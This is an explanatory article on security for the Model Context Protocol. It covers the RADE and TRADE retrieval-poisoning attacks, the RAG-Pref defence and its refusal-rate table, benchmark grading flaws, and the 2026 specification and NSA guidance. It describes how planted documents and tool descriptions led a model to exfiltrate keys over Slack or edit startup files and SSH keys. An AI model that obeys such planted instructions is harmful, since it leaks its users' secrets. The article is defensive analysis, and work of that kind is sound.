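Another method, which Halloran calls RAG-Pref, worked better and requires no training. It keeps two databases, one with examples of behaviour to follow and one with examples to avoid. When a request arrives, the software finds the closest examples in each and adds them to the model's instructions, telling it to imitate the first group and not the second. The software finds these examples with the same kind of search by meaning that RADE exploits.

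| Model | Original | Better of the two training methods | RAG-Pref alone | RAG-Pref with training (best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 32% | 47% | 63% | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 45% | 95% | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15% | 40% | 28% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14% | 15% | 59% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 16% | 19% | 64% | 68% |

Training barely raised the refusal rates of the two DeepSeek models, which had learned to reason step by step from a larger model's output. RAG-Pref roughly quadrupled those rates. Preparing its databases for the 14-billion-parameter model took about six seconds, compared with 13.3 hours for DPO, though answering the test requests then took somewhat longer with RAG-Pref.

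Examples of what to avoid seem to matter. When Halloran supplied only good examples, as ordinary retrieval would, two of the models refused less often than with no examples at all. Halloran also gives a proof that the bad examples add information. If *X* is the request, *G* the good examples, *B* the bad ones and *Y* the answer, then *I(Y; B | X, G)*, the information *B* carries about *Y* once *X* and *G* are known, is greater than zero. The proof assumes that the examples a model sees affect its answers. It shows that bad examples change what the model writes, but not that they make it refuse more, so only the experiments support the safety claim.

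These percentages are averages over ten answers, so they can't be compared with the earlier 23.8%. The 2025 follow-up had warned against such averages because they "drastically oversell security". In its best result, Llama-3.1-8B with both DPO and RAG-Pref refused 97% of the time on average but strictly refused only 79.8% of requests, so about one attack in five got through at least once in ten tries.

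The same process also produced both the examples and the test requests, so many test requests probably had a close match in the database. An attacker who worded requests differently might succeed more often. Halloran leaves attacks designed to evade RAG-Pref to future work.

RAG-Pref's effect on legitimate requests is less clear. The owner of a computer may want to add an SSH key, and a model that refuses every such request is safer but less useful. In the follow-up, the models accepted nearly all of 171 harmless requests. But Halloran got these by asking Claude for useful examples of each tool, and few of them may look like attacks. The 2026 paper checks helpfulness with general conversation benchmarks, which don't measure how often a model refuses legitimate requests that resemble attacks.

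### How far the figures apply to current models

The models in both sets of measurements have between 1 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than Llama-3.3-70B, let alone the frontier models of 2026. The 47% figure is therefore not a limit on what safety training can achieve in larger models.

A frontier model's measured resistance to prompt injection would be relevant to RADE and TRADE, but much less so to the direct requests, where the instruction comes from the user. Even for RADE, it would be an imperfect measure. In Radosevich and Halloran's example, the user told Claude to act on whatever it found, which even a model trained to ignore instructions in documents might treat as permission to follow them. A benchmark in which the user only asks for a summary is an easier test.

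The way a benchmark measures attack success also matters. In *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) re-examined their own experiment, in which four small open models used harmless test tools through an MCP-style interface. Some of the tool descriptions contained instructions to forward data. The original grading program could record an attack only when the descriptions had been altered, and in those cases it counted some runs as attacks even though the model had done exactly what the user asked.

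Ahmed and Abbas reclassified 58 supposed attacks or hijack attempts as authorised, harmless work, leaving three transfers of protected data and one case of unauthorised forwarding. The experiment's 10,200 recorded runs came from only 180 distinct requests.

A related limitation is that Halloran's figures measure refusals, not completed attacks. A small model may agree to help and then call the wrong tool, which does no damage but still counts as a failure to refuse.

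### Authorization rules

MCP already had authorization rules when Radosevich and Halloran posted their paper. The version dated 26 March 2025 made them optional and limited them to servers reached over HTTP, the protocol of the web (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Local servers, which communicate with the host through standard input and output, were supposed to get their credentials from the environment instead of following the rules. The Model Context Protocol authorization text still contains these provisions.

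Claude Desktop started all four of the paper's servers as local programs, so these rules did not apply to them. Following the advice on credentials would have put secrets in environment variables, where the Everything server's debugging tool could read them.

The maintainers tightened the rules for remote servers in the specification of 28 July 2026. A remote server typically relies on a separate authorization server, which asks the user for permission and gives the host a code to exchange for an access token. A host that deals with several authorization servers could be tricked into sending one server's code to another. Under the changes listed by Model Context Protocol (2026), the host must check any issuer's name that comes with a code before using the code, and must not reuse its credentials for one authorization server with another.

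None of this would have stopped the paper's attacks, even on remote servers. Claude would have had a valid token from the right issuer and the user's permission to use it, and the attacks worked by influencing what Claude did with that access.

The authorization text advises hosts to request only the permissions they need, which could have helped in one case. If the Slack token had allowed Claude to read messages but not post them, Claude could still have found the keys but could not have sent them over Slack.

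### The July 2026 specification

Most of the new specification is about running MCP at large scale. The main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The biggest change makes the protocol "stateless", meaning each request now carries everything the server needs to handle it, so any copy of the server can answer. This change does not address whether a model should write to a startup file.

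Two smaller changes come closer to the paper's subject.

One change to the protocol lets a server pause in the middle of a task and ask the user for missing information or confirmation. The head of product at Supabase, a database company, said in the announcement that its tools would be able to ask users to confirm a query that would delete data. A file server could do the same before changing a startup file or a list of SSH keys. That might have stopped RADE if the user had read the question, but not a direct request, because the attacker could confirm it. The server's developer has to add the check.

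The maintainers also decided to phase out Roots, a feature that let the host specify which folders a server should work in. They suggest naming folders in tool parameters, resource addresses or the server's configuration instead. These are not equally safe. The model fills in tool parameters, so an attacker who deceived the model could get it to name any folder. The model can't bypass a limit in the configuration if the server enforces it and the model can't edit the file. Radosevich and Halloran's Filesystem server already had a limit in its configuration, but they had set it to the whole home directory.

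The specification still leaves approval to the host. According to the Model Context Protocol overview, hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but the protocol cannot enforce this. The requirement is also not formally binding, because "must" has that meaning in the overview only when capitalized, and here it is in lower case.

### The NSA's guidance

The NSA's guidance is more relevant to the paper than the protocol changes are, because much of it concerns what a server can access once a model is using it. The table shows how the guidance's main recommendations apply to the 2025 attacks.

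| NSA recommendation | Likely effect on the attacks |
|---|---|
| Run tools in a sandbox and deny servers access to files they don't need | Would block the startup-file and SSH-key attacks, whether direct or through RADE, and theft from files outside the permitted folders |
| Filter outgoing connections | Little effect if Slack is an approved destination, unless the filter also recognises API keys |
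| Inspect each tool's output before passing it on | Might catch RADE's planted document, but not a direct request |
| Sign messages | None, because the messages were genuine |
| Log every tool call | Would help investigators afterwards, but would not prevent the attack |

A sandbox would not have protected the keys in the Everything server's environment, since a program can always read its own environment variables. Following the principle behind the recommendation, which is to give each server only what it needs, would have kept the keys out of that environment.

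The NSA suggests scanning output for forbidden keywords and signs of prompt injection, but malicious text can be hard to detect. The text planted in the RADE attack, for example, looked like a description of a product feature. The NSA also cautions that security proxies designed for MCP are still at an early stage.

The NSA also recommends local servers for private data, to reduce the risk of leaks. This keeps the data away from an outside server operator but does not protect it from a deceived model. All of the paper's attacks used local servers.

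### A later case: GitHub

The NSA, drawing on a 2025 report by Invariant Labs, describes a similar problem with the GitHub MCP server. Users gave the server broad permission to act for them, which could cover both their public and private repositories. A malicious or compromised tool could then read private content and publish it in a public repository without the user's knowledge.

As in the Slack demonstration, the danger came from combining access to secrets with a way to publish them. Each action was within the permissions the user had granted, so checking the token more carefully would not have helped.

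GitHub, by contrast, is an online service with its own permissions, so a user can limit a token to certain repositories. A token limited to public repositories would have prevented access to the private ones. Someone who needs the model to work on both would have to use separate sessions with separate tokens, or check each change before the model publishes it.
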